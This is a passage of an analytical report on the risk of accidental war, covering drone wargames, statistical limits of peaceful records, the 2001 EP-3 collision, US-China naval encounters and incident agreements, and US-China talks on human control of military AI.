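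The time available to decide and the existing level of tension probably matter most, because they affect whether an accident looks like the start of an attack. US-Soviet relations were terrible in 1983, but nobody in Washington had to decide within minutes how to protect American forces from a second strike. Pakistani officers briefly faced an unexplained missile in their airspace, but they did so during a calm period. None of the four accidents both happened during an acute crisis between the two governments and put pressure on them to decide at once.

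That makes these accidents weak evidence about the most dangerous situation. Researchers also cannot tell from them which condition prevented war, because none of them led to war. To find out, they would need accidents that did lead to war, or an experiment.

### Wargames with and without a crew

Lin-Greenberg ran such an experiment on one of these conditions, the loss of life. For *Wargame of Drones* (2022), he recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly divided them into seven teams. Each team acted as an American planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a crisis between two invented countries, Katunia and the American ally Dakastan.

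In every game, Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage fell in Katunia. The scenario differed only in what the teams heard about the aircraft. Four teams heard that it was a Predator drone, and the other three heard that it was an MC-12 whose crew of four had died.

| Result | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
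| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Recommended a military recovery operation | 1, "if easy" | 2 |
| Worried about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

The teams that lost a drone chose diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts or a show of force. Some players joked about the loss, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." The teams that lost a crew were angrier, but they still tried to limit the fighting. One chose to hit a single missile site from friendly airspace, and another chose to target aircraft hangars to keep casualties low.

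Seven games is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be pure chance. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes regardless of the type of aircraft, the probability that they would be exactly the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35, or about 3%.

The crew always died in the games, so the games alone cannot show whether players were responding to the crew's presence or to its death. Lin-Greenberg therefore also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose harsher responses for a crewed aircraft than for an uncrewed one, even when the pilot was captured or rescued.

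Real events suggest that states retaliate less when they lose a drone than when they lose a crewed aircraft. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. When Iran destroyed a $130 million American drone in 2019, President Trump called off air strikes, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead. Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if somebody had been aboard.

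The experiment has clear limits as evidence about accidents. Katunia fired on purpose, and players might have been more forgiving, or more suspicious, if it had apologised for a software error. All the players advised the American side. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) raised the question of whether Chinese or Russian officers would react in the same way, which the study does not answer. Elected leaders, who have to face the public, might also react differently.

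Drones could also make incidents more common. In another of Lin-Greenberg's games, players were more willing to shoot down a drone because they expected little retaliation. Governments may also send drones where they would not risk a pilot. Nobody knows whether having more incidents, each less dangerous, would raise or lower the overall risk of war. If a drone causes an accident that kills people, the incident is no less dangerous than one involving a crewed aircraft.

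### How much a peaceful record can prove

Even if historians found 100 comparable accidents between armed rivals, none of which led to war, that record would not be enough to show that the risk is close to zero. The number is only an illustration, since nobody seems to have compiled such a list.

If each accident has the same probability *p* of starting a war, independently of the others, the probability of 100 peaceful outcomes is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which so good a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

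(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.03.

A risk of 3% per accident is therefore still just compatible with the record. At that rate, the probability of at least one war in the next ten accidents would be

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26,

or about 26%. The table gives the same limits for other records.

| Record | Upper limit per accident | Upper limit over ten more |
|---|---|---|
| 4 accidents, no wars | 53% | over 99% |
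| 100 accidents, no wars | 3% | 26% |
| 100 accidents, one war | 4.7% | 38% |
| 300 accidents, no wars | 1% | 10% |
| 3,000 accidents, no wars | 0.1% | 1% |

These are upper limits, not best guesses. If someone initially treated every risk of war per accident from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after 100 peaceful accidents they would estimate a probability of 10 ÷ 111, or about 9%, that at least one of the next ten would start a war. Most people would start with a lower estimate of the risk because wars are rare, and would end with a lower one. The first row shows that the four accidents described above prove almost nothing about the risk by themselves.

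Treating accidents as independent and equally risky makes the record look more informative than it is. If 95 of the 100 accidents happened in calm periods and five in crises, the upper limit on the chance that an accident in a crisis starts a war would be about 45%, because the other 95 would be weak evidence about crises. Accidents also cluster. If the 100 had occurred in 20 confrontations, with the same few leaders handling all the accidents in each, it might be fairer to count 20 observations, which would raise the limit to about 14% per confrontation. And one accident can make the next more dangerous, as the loss of the Korean airliner did for the Soviet false alarm three weeks later.

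Counting unreported accidents would probably lower the estimated risk of war. A government can hide a near miss but not a war, so nearly all the unreported accidents must have ended peacefully. If there were 200 of them, the upper limit on the chance that an accident leads to war would fall from 3% to 1%. But accidents that stay secret are probably milder, with few deaths and no public anger, so they are weaker evidence about serious ones.

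Historians may also have classified some accidental wars as deliberate, because if an accident persuades leaders to fight, the archives will contain an order to attack. Counting even one such war among the 100 accidents would raise the limit to 4.7%. Studying only the wars carries the opposite danger. As an article from the Modern War Institute points out, analysts who ignore the disputes that countries settled peacefully will misjudge their rivals.

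The record of accidents is also subject to survivorship bias. If an accident had led to a nuclear war that killed everyone, nobody would be left to study it, so researchers will always find a record without such a war, whether the risk was tiny or the world was lucky. Philosophers disagree about how much this should weaken our confidence in conclusions drawn from the record. But the bias applies fully only to wars that leave no survivors. A naval battle or even a limited nuclear exchange would leave historians to record it, so the absence of those is still real evidence.

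## Encounters between US and Chinese forces, and the rules meant to contain them

Many analysts think an accident at sea or in the air is among the most likely triggers of a war between the United States and China. In 2022, Magnier reported in *Unanswered phones, missed signals* that experts and former officials considered the risk of a collision or misunderstanding getting out of control the highest since 2001. More ships, submarines and aircraft were crowding the waters around China, while contact between the two governments had almost stopped. Amanda Hsiao of the International Crisis Group thought a standoff like the 11-day one in 2001 would now take much longer to resolve.

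Magnier also wrote that an unintended war was unlikely. That is consistent with the claim, because an accident could be among the most likely triggers of a war that is itself very unlikely. But ranking the triggers requires comparing accidents with deliberate causes, such as a Chinese decision to attack Taiwan, and evidence of crowded seas and unanswered phones doesn't help much with that comparison. Some of the evidence is also out of date, since the two militaries resumed regular safety talks in 2024. Past collisions and near-collisions between their forces are a better test of the claim.

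### The EP-3 collision of 2001

Shortly after nine on the morning of 1 April 2001, two Chinese F-8 fighters intercepted a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft with 24 people aboard, about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. One of the fighters collided with the EP-3 and crashed into the sea. Searchers never found its pilot, Wang Wei.

The American pilot, Shane Osborn, told The Wire China (2026) that Wang had approached too fast and pulled up his fighter's nose to slow down, which lifted the jet into the EP-3's left propeller. The EP-3 rolled upside down and fell thousands of feet before Osborn regained control. He landed at a Chinese naval air base on Hainan 26 minutes after the collision. The crew had called for help on the emergency frequency, but nobody answered.

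China said the EP-3 had suddenly veered into Wang's aircraft. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral and naval pilot, replied that a slow aircraft could not overtake a fast one, but this was a weak argument because the fighter had slowed down to fly beside the EP-3. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) contains better evidence. The United States had formally protested about dangerous interceptions three months before the collision, and a video from January showed the same fighter struggling to maintain its airspeed about 20 feet from an American aircraft. Wang probably misjudged a close pass, but the two governments never agreed on the cause.

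Osborn also claims that the second Chinese pilot moved in behind the damaged EP-3, asked for permission to shoot it down and was refused. He does not explain how he knows this. If he is right, a different radio reply could have turned the accident into an attack.

### Nobody at the foreign ministry

Prueher began phoning the Chinese foreign ministry that Sunday morning, but nobody would take his calls. Officials received him that evening, about 12 hours after the collision. Darryl Johnson, a State Department official who helped manage the crisis, told an interviewer for ADST (2016), an archive of diplomats' recollections, that most of China's senior leaders had reportedly been out planting trees.

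Admiral Dennis Blair, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, heard a fuller explanation at a seminar in Beijing several years later. Beijing had received five different reports from Hainan, whose senders included the navy, the army, the local Communist Party secretary and the governor. Chinese participants confirmed to Blair that their government had not known what to do, so the silence that Americans might have taken for hostility was at least partly due to confusion.

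Meanwhile, China detained the crew. An American general first saw them around midnight on 3 April, after nearly three days. Osborn says interrogators questioned him for eight hours at a time and threatened to try him for murder and espionage. President Jiang Zemin demanded that the United States accept full responsibility and stop its surveillance flights along the Chinese coast.

*Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States* (Tang, 2009), a memoir by Tang Jiaxuan, the Chinese foreign minister at the time, describes the pressure on Beijing. American warships were waiting off Hainan, and some Chinese citizens wanted the government to put the crew on trial. Tang thought the collision only seemed accidental, because American surveillance flights had become more frequent and come closer to China. He had a point, since more flights meant more interceptions. But the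 flights were in international airspace and did not require Wang to fly so close.

### Two uses of "very sorry"

Prueher spent the first two days arguing about who was to blame. Then Kenneth Lieberthal, an American China scholar who was in Beijing, told him that the Chinese would never admit fault. Prueher and Secretary of State Colin Powell decided to stop discussing blame and call the event a collision. Powell had already been insisting that it was an accident and that China had not meant to bring down an American aircraft.

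The two sides still had to agree on an apology. Tang wanted the Americans to apologise for the collision, for Wang's death and for landing without permission. The Americans sent a first draft on 5 April, and Tang counted six drafts before the two sides agreed. Adding "very" to "sorry" ended the deadlock, according to the Los Angeles Times article *‘Very Sorry’ Proves to Be Key Phrase*.

The final text, *Letter from Ambassador Prueher to Chinese Minister of Foreign Affairs Tang* (Prueher, 2001), used "very sorry" twice, once for the loss suffered by the Chinese people and Wang's family, and once because the aircraft's entry into Chinese airspace and its landing "did not have verbal clearance". Prueher did not apologise for the collision or accept blame for it.

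Unusually, the negotiators agreed on the letter only in English. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that this left the Chinese government free to translate it itself. Tang chose words that can mean either deep regret or a deep apology. The wording worked because it let both governments claim success. Tang told the Chinese public that the United States had apologised, while American officials told their public that it had not.

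The crew flew home on 12 April. The United States resumed surveillance flights on 7 May. A Russian cargo plane carried the EP-3 out of Hainan in pieces, the last of which left in July. China asked for about $1 million in costs. The Pentagon offered $34,567, which China rejected.

Johnson remembered the breakthrough coming when Jiang returned from a trip to Latin America. He seems to be mistaken, because Jiang was not due back until 17 April, days after the crew got home. Tang writes that Hu Jintao, then vice president, was in charge in Beijing and that Chinese and American diplomats held 11 rounds of talks between 5 and 10 April.

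### What the collision shows about escalation

This was a serious accident between two nuclear-armed countries that were already on poor terms, but it did not come close to starting a war. Blair saw none of the intelligence signs that would have accompanied a planned attack, and told the defence secretary so. China also had reasons to be careful, because it was about to join the World Trade Organization and wanted to host the 2008 Olympics.

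But Osborn's landing was also very lucky. If the EP-3 had crashed, all 24 Americans aboard would have died, and none could have explained that it was an accident. Osborn thinks Americans might have believed China had shot the plane down. Washington would have had to rely on whatever its own sensors had recorded and the word of the surviving Chinese pilot.

The American participants disagree about whether the same accident would end as peacefully today. Prueher thinks it would be harder to resolve, partly because he had known Jiang personally and doubts that Xi Jinping has such a relationship with anyone. Blair expects the same outcome, because he cannot see how either side would gain by escalating. Blair's argument is stronger, but it holds only if both governments correctly understand what happened, and in 2001 Beijing took days to sort out its own reports.

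### Near misses since 2018

On 30 September 2018 a Chinese destroyer passed close to the bow of the American destroyer USS Decatur near Gaven Reef, in the disputed Spratly Islands, and the Decatur turned to avoid a collision. *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) reports that American and Chinese warships have come within 40 metres of each other, apparently in this encounter. It also reports that aircraft from the two countries have come within six metres of each other.

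The Chinese captain was evidently trying to drive the Decatur away, not to hit it. Manoeuvres like this are dangerous because they leave no time to correct a mistake or a fault. At 20 knots a ship covers 40 metres in about four seconds. When the crew of the McCain lost track of who was steering in 2017, more than three minutes passed before their ship hit the tanker. If something similar had happened on the Decatur, nobody would have had time to correct it, and the Chinese crew would probably have thought the Americans had rammed them.

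On 11 August 2025, a Chinese navy ship and another Chinese vessel collided while chasing a Philippine ship near Scarborough Shoal, a reef that both China and the Philippines claim. Several Chinese coast guard personnel may have died, according to Responsible Statecraft's *US stirring up more trouble in China-Philippines naval clash*. Since the two ships that collided were Chinese, Beijing had nobody to retaliate against. The accident would have been much more dangerous if the navy ship had hit the Philippine ship.

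In *As South China Sea confrontations ramp up*, Su Mon and Buenaventura (2026) counted such events in the South China Sea from 1 January 2025 to 27 May 2026. They work for ACLED, which collects data on conflicts.

| Type of event | Number |
|---|---|
| Collisions or contact causing damage | 3 |
| Confrontations, such as boarding or using water cannon | 16 |
| Harassment, such as blocking, lasers and near collisions | 56 |
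| Movements of forces | 134 |
| Military exercises | 176 |

The top three rows add up to 75 events in 512 days, or about one a week. None led to war. Su Mon and Buenaventura think open conflict is unlikely, though they say the risk of miscalculation has grown.

These figures are only weak evidence about the risk of a US-China war. They cover every country active in the area, and most of the confrontations they describe involved China and the Philippines or Vietnam. They combine 2025 and 2026 in one total, so they cannot show whether incidents became more common between the two years. They also leave out peaceful encounters, so they cannot show how often a meeting between ships turns hostile.

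### How the Philippines could draw in the United States

Many of the most dangerous encounters involve Philippine ships, and the United States has promised to help defend the Philippines. Their 1951 Mutual Defense Treaty requires each country to act, in accordance with its own constitutional processes, if the other comes under armed attack in the Pacific. The treaty also covers attacks on either country's armed forces, government ships and aircraft. It does not specify what kind of help to send, so an American president would not automatically have to go to war.

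In 2024 the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., said that the death of a Filipino in a confrontation would cross a red line. After the August 2025 collision, the head of the Philippine armed forces repeated this and said that such a death could be grounds for invoking the treaty.

Suppose a Chinese coast guard ship chasing a Philippine boat has a steering fault, hits the boat and kills a sailor. An accident is not an armed attack, but Philippine leaders would have little reason to believe the collision was accidental, because the ship had been chasing the boat on purpose. They had also already told their public that a death would cross a red line. The US government could still decide that its mutual defense treaty with the Philippines did not apply, though this would somewhat damage its reputation as an ally.

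The treaty also makes a deliberate Chinese attack less likely. Su Mon and Buenaventura think repeated American promises to defend the Philippines probably help keep the peace, because China would not want to fight the United States over uninhabited islets when it cares much more about Taiwan. Deterrence works less well against accidents, but it gives Chinese commanders a reason to order their captains to keep a safer distance.

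### A destroyer and a drone boat

On the evening of 15 June 2026, a Chinese Type 052D destroyer encountered an uncrewed American boat about 73 miles northwest of the Philippine island of Luzon. The boat, a solar-powered Lightfish 12 feet long and weighing 305 pounds, belonged to the Californian company Seasats and was crossing the Pacific.

*Chinese Destroyer’s Encounter With U.S. Drone Boat Highlights Future Rules Of Engagement* (Altman and Rogoway, 2026) reports that the boat tracked the destroyer on radar from about 10 nautical miles and filmed it from a few hundred metres. Staff at Seasats, who monitor nearby traffic remotely, learned of the encounter at once and saw the destroyer change course and apparently observe the boat. Nobody fired. Seasats later discussed the encounter with the US military but would not give details.

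Cory Alpert, a former White House official, argued in an article for the Lowy Institute (2026), an Australian research institute, that military planners had not prepared for start-ups that may have commercial reasons to approach a warship. Planners assume that a government sent any vessel that gets close. Seasats has also published pictures of Chinese ships near Guam and Taiwan, and Alpert thinks such encounters help it attract investors and customers. Beijing responded to the June encounter by warning that close approaches to its navy could lead to escalation.

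Alpert seems right about the incentive, but his account makes the boat sound more threatening than it was. He imagines a hull "barrelling toward a warship", but Altman and Rogoway note that the Lightfish is far too slow to chase a destroyer. It is also unclear whether the company steered it towards this one.

### Why its purpose was hard to judge

A captain who meets an unfamiliar crewed ship can call it by radio, watch the people on deck and see whether they respond to a warning. A drone boat may not answer, and from a distance the same hull could hold a camera or explosives. Its owner can mark it with a name or flag, but an attacker can do that too.

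Electronic identification is not conclusive either. Ships broadcast their name, position and course through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which has no built-in protection against false signals. In June 2021 somebody faked AIS data to make it look as if a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate were sailing towards a Russian-occupied naval base in Crimea, when both ships were in port elsewhere.

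Even if the Chinese captain had known that the boat was privately owned, it would not have reassured him much. Seasats has contracts with the US military, and a Lightfish was on the pier at a naval exercise in Britain in July 2026. Ukraine had already damaged Russia's Black Sea Fleet with explosive drone boats, and that July American forces used them in combat for the first time, against Iranian targets. The next Chinese captain who sees an American drone boat will therefore have more reason to worry than the captain in June did.

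Most drone boats are still harmless. Seasats' chief executive, Mike Flanigan, says the company's boats meet commercial ships almost every day. But a captain may reasonably fire on a drone boat even when an attack is very unlikely, if sinking a harmless one would have only minor consequences.

Some invented numbers show how. Suppose a captain regards losing the warship as costing 1,000 units and sinking a harmless drone boat as costing 1. If an attack would certainly sink the warship and firing would certainly prevent it, firing looks better once the probability *p* of an attack satisfies

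1,000 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.001.

A one-in-1,000 chance of an attack would be enough. If the boat were a crewed fishing vessel, and killing the crew by mistake counted as a loss of 200 units, *p* would have to exceed 200 ÷ 1,200, or about 17%.

For the same reason, sinking a drone boat can do more harm than it seems. If its owner's government is likely to retaliate, the harm from a mistake might be 50 units, which would raise the threshold for firing to nearly 5%. Altman and Rogoway expect navies to sink drone boats more readily than crewed vessels, just as they already shoot down drones more readily than crewed aircraft, and the wargames with crewed and uncrewed aircraft support this. But a captain used to firing early at small boats may fire at one with people aboard.

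The law does not settle what either government could do next. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship must have an officer in command and a crew under military discipline. Another Lowy Institute article discusses whether an uncrewed warship can claim a right of self-defence, and whether its government could invoke self-defence after losing it in an attack that killed nobody. The Lightfish was not a warship, so Washington would have had even less reason to treat its loss as an attack on the United States.

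### What the existing agreements require

The model for most rules on naval encounters is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of collisions and dangerous manoeuvres. It requires captains to follow the international collision regulations strictly and keep clear of ships they are watching, and it forbids them to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at those ships. Naval officers from both sides meet every year to review incidents.

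Anthony and colleagues credit the agreement with improving understanding between the two militaries, even when relations were bad in the 1980s. The meetings continued after the Soviet collapse and Russia's seizure of Crimea, though Anthony and colleagues list none after May 2021. The agreement's success is hard to measure, because navies may also have behaved better for other reasons. One likely strength is that, at the meetings, professional sailors discuss seamanship rather than politics.

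The agreement defines warships and aircraft as crewed. On a strict reading, it therefore did not protect the American Reaper drone that a Russian jet hit over the Black Sea in 2023.

The United States and China have never signed an equivalent. Their Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 commits them to safety talks but contains no detailed rules for captains. After the EP-3 collision, China chose not to use the agreement and had its foreign ministry lead the talks. China suspended the meetings in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. Critics cited by Nghiên cứu Biển Đông, a Vietnamese research site on the South China Sea, say the agreement is not binding and depends on the political mood.

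In April 2014 more than 20 navies, including those of the US and China, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. It gives ships standard signals and procedures to use when they meet unexpectedly. The code is voluntary, and nobody checks compliance. It also applies only to navies, although coast guards are involved in many of the worst confrontations in the South China Sea. In 2016 Singapore proposed extending the code to coast guards. The other Southeast Asian governments did not object, but China resisted.

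Later in 2014 the American and Chinese defence ministries signed two memoranda. One covers notifying each other of major military activities. The other sets rules of behaviour for encounters, based largely on the collision regulations and the new code. Anthony and colleagues write that it leaves out encounters between aircraft, but the ministries added an annex on those in 2015.

| Agreement | Main requirement | Uncrewed vessels |
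|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 (US-Soviet) | Keep clear and do not simulate attacks | Do not count as warships |
| Consultative agreement, 1998 (US-China) | Hold regular talks on safety | Officers could discuss them |
| Code for encounters, 2014 (over 20 navies) | Use standard signals and procedures | Seems to have no specific rules |
| Memorandum on encounters, 2014 (US-China) | Follow agreed rules of behaviour | Seems to have no specific rules |
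| Memorandum on notification, 2014 (US-China) | Share information about major activities | Not about encounters |

The international collision regulations do not exempt uncrewed vessels. But they require a proper lookout by sight and hearing, and it is debatable whether cameras, microphones and software meet this requirement. Flanigan says drone boats should follow the regulations where possible and always keep out of the way of crewed vessels. This policy is sensible, but other companies and navies don't have to adopt it.

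Both the code and the memorandum on encounters were in force when the Chinese destroyer cut across the Decatur's bow. Such rules can do little about a captain who breaks them on purpose, but they are more useful against accidents, because a ship that keeps its distance gives others time to react to a fault. A ship moving at 20 knots, for example, takes three minutes to cover a nautical mile.

### Calls that go unanswered

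Since 2008 the two militaries have also had a crisis line. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) explains that one side sends a request for a call or videoconference, and the other has at least 48 hours to respond. Top officials can talk sooner if both sides want to.

In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea, and the Pentagon called the phone line between the two militaries. "No one answered. It just rang," recalled Kristen Gunness, then an adviser at the Pentagon. It took about 24 hours for officials from the two sides to speak. In February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. His ministry said Washington had not created "the proper atmosphere". David Sedney, who negotiated the line for the Pentagon, recalls that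 Chinese staff answered test calls and holiday greetings but referred anything sensitive to their leaders, after which nothing happened.

Part of the explanation is that China's political leaders consult slowly and its generals have little freedom to settle matters with a foreign counterpart. Chinese officials also suspect that Americans want a hotline so they can provoke China and then talk their way out of the consequences.

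The two governments have a similar disagreement in their safety talks. In Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety* (2026), the Chinese navy agrees that communication can prevent miscalculation, but also objects to American surveillance close to China's coast. Beijing thinks American forces could prevent accidents most simply by staying farther away, and fewer encounters would indeed mean fewer accidents. The United States replies that it has a legal right to operate there and that China flies surveillance missions too. Neither government is likely to give way, so rules for safe encounters are probably the most they can agree on.

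The military channels were working again in late 2026. *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* (UA.News) reports that the talks under the 1998 agreement resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since. The latest round was in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026. A separate group on crisis communication met in Washington earlier that month, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (Global Times, 2026). Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, told the newspaper that the two sides should keep refining their rules because even an unintended incident could have wider consequences.

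These meetings are useful, but they took place while relations were fairly good. Presidents Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen during the Shanghai talks. China has tended to close its channels when angry, so meetings held in a calm year do not show whether anyone would answer the phone after a fatal collision.

### Agreements on AI

In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was important but narrow. It did not define control, and neither government can inspect the other's systems to verify that humans have it. The agreement would also allow a launch that a human ordered because of a false warning from an AI system.

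Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). In September, before Xi visited Washington, American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of security incidents involving AI.

The two governments described the result of the summit differently. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) compares their statements. The US announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with an exchange due by November. China said the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and that AI must remain under human control. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. By early December, there seemed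 to be no public report that the exchange had taken place or that the channel was working.

An incident channel would also depend on governments being willing to admit mistakes. To use one after US forces called off the boarding of the Chinese cargo ship that spring, Washington would have had to disclose an error that Beijing may not have known about. It would have had much more reason to do so if a boarding party had already been on the ship.

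Shortly before the September summit, an American and a Chinese researcher published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), summarised in the Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants the US and China to let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Otherwise, the country attacked might have only minutes to decide whether a malfunctioning program or a hostile government was responsible.

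Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes barring AI from independently deciding whether to use nuclear weapons or independently attacking nuclear command systems. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the US and Chinese governments do not use the phrase for very different degrees of autonomy. Neither government has endorsed the proposals. Some American officials fear that restraints would slow their country's progress.

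### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre proposed, among other measures, an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 agreement. For drone boats, this seems more suitable than a definition of human control, because a Chinese captain can see how close an American boat comes and whether it turns away, but not whether a person is supervising it.

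Such an agreement could set a minimum distance between drone boats and warships and require each boat to broadcast an identity that others can verify. Anthony and colleagues recommend using cryptography to check where AIS messages come from, which would make it harder to impersonate a harmless boat. Owners could also provide a telephone number that somebody always answers. Seasats already has staff watching its boats, so this would add little work for a company like it.

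A captain could not rely on the rules unless they covered private boats. Governments could require compliance as a condition of registering a boat or selling to the armed forces. The rules would also need to cover coast guards, which China has already resisted including in the 2014 code.

An attacker could still follow the rules until the last few minutes. A minimum distance would help even then, because a captain could treat a boat crossing it as a clear warning and would have less reason to fire on one that stayed outside. The rule would work less well after a software fault, since a harmless boat that drifted inside the limit would look like an attacker. The agreement would therefore also need a signal for a boat that is out of control, which would help only if the captain believed it.

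China has a practical reason to want rules for meeting American drone boats near its coast, because its destroyers will keep meeting them whether or not it accepts their right to be there. China might object that the rules would imply such a right, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 on how their ships should behave despite serious disagreements.
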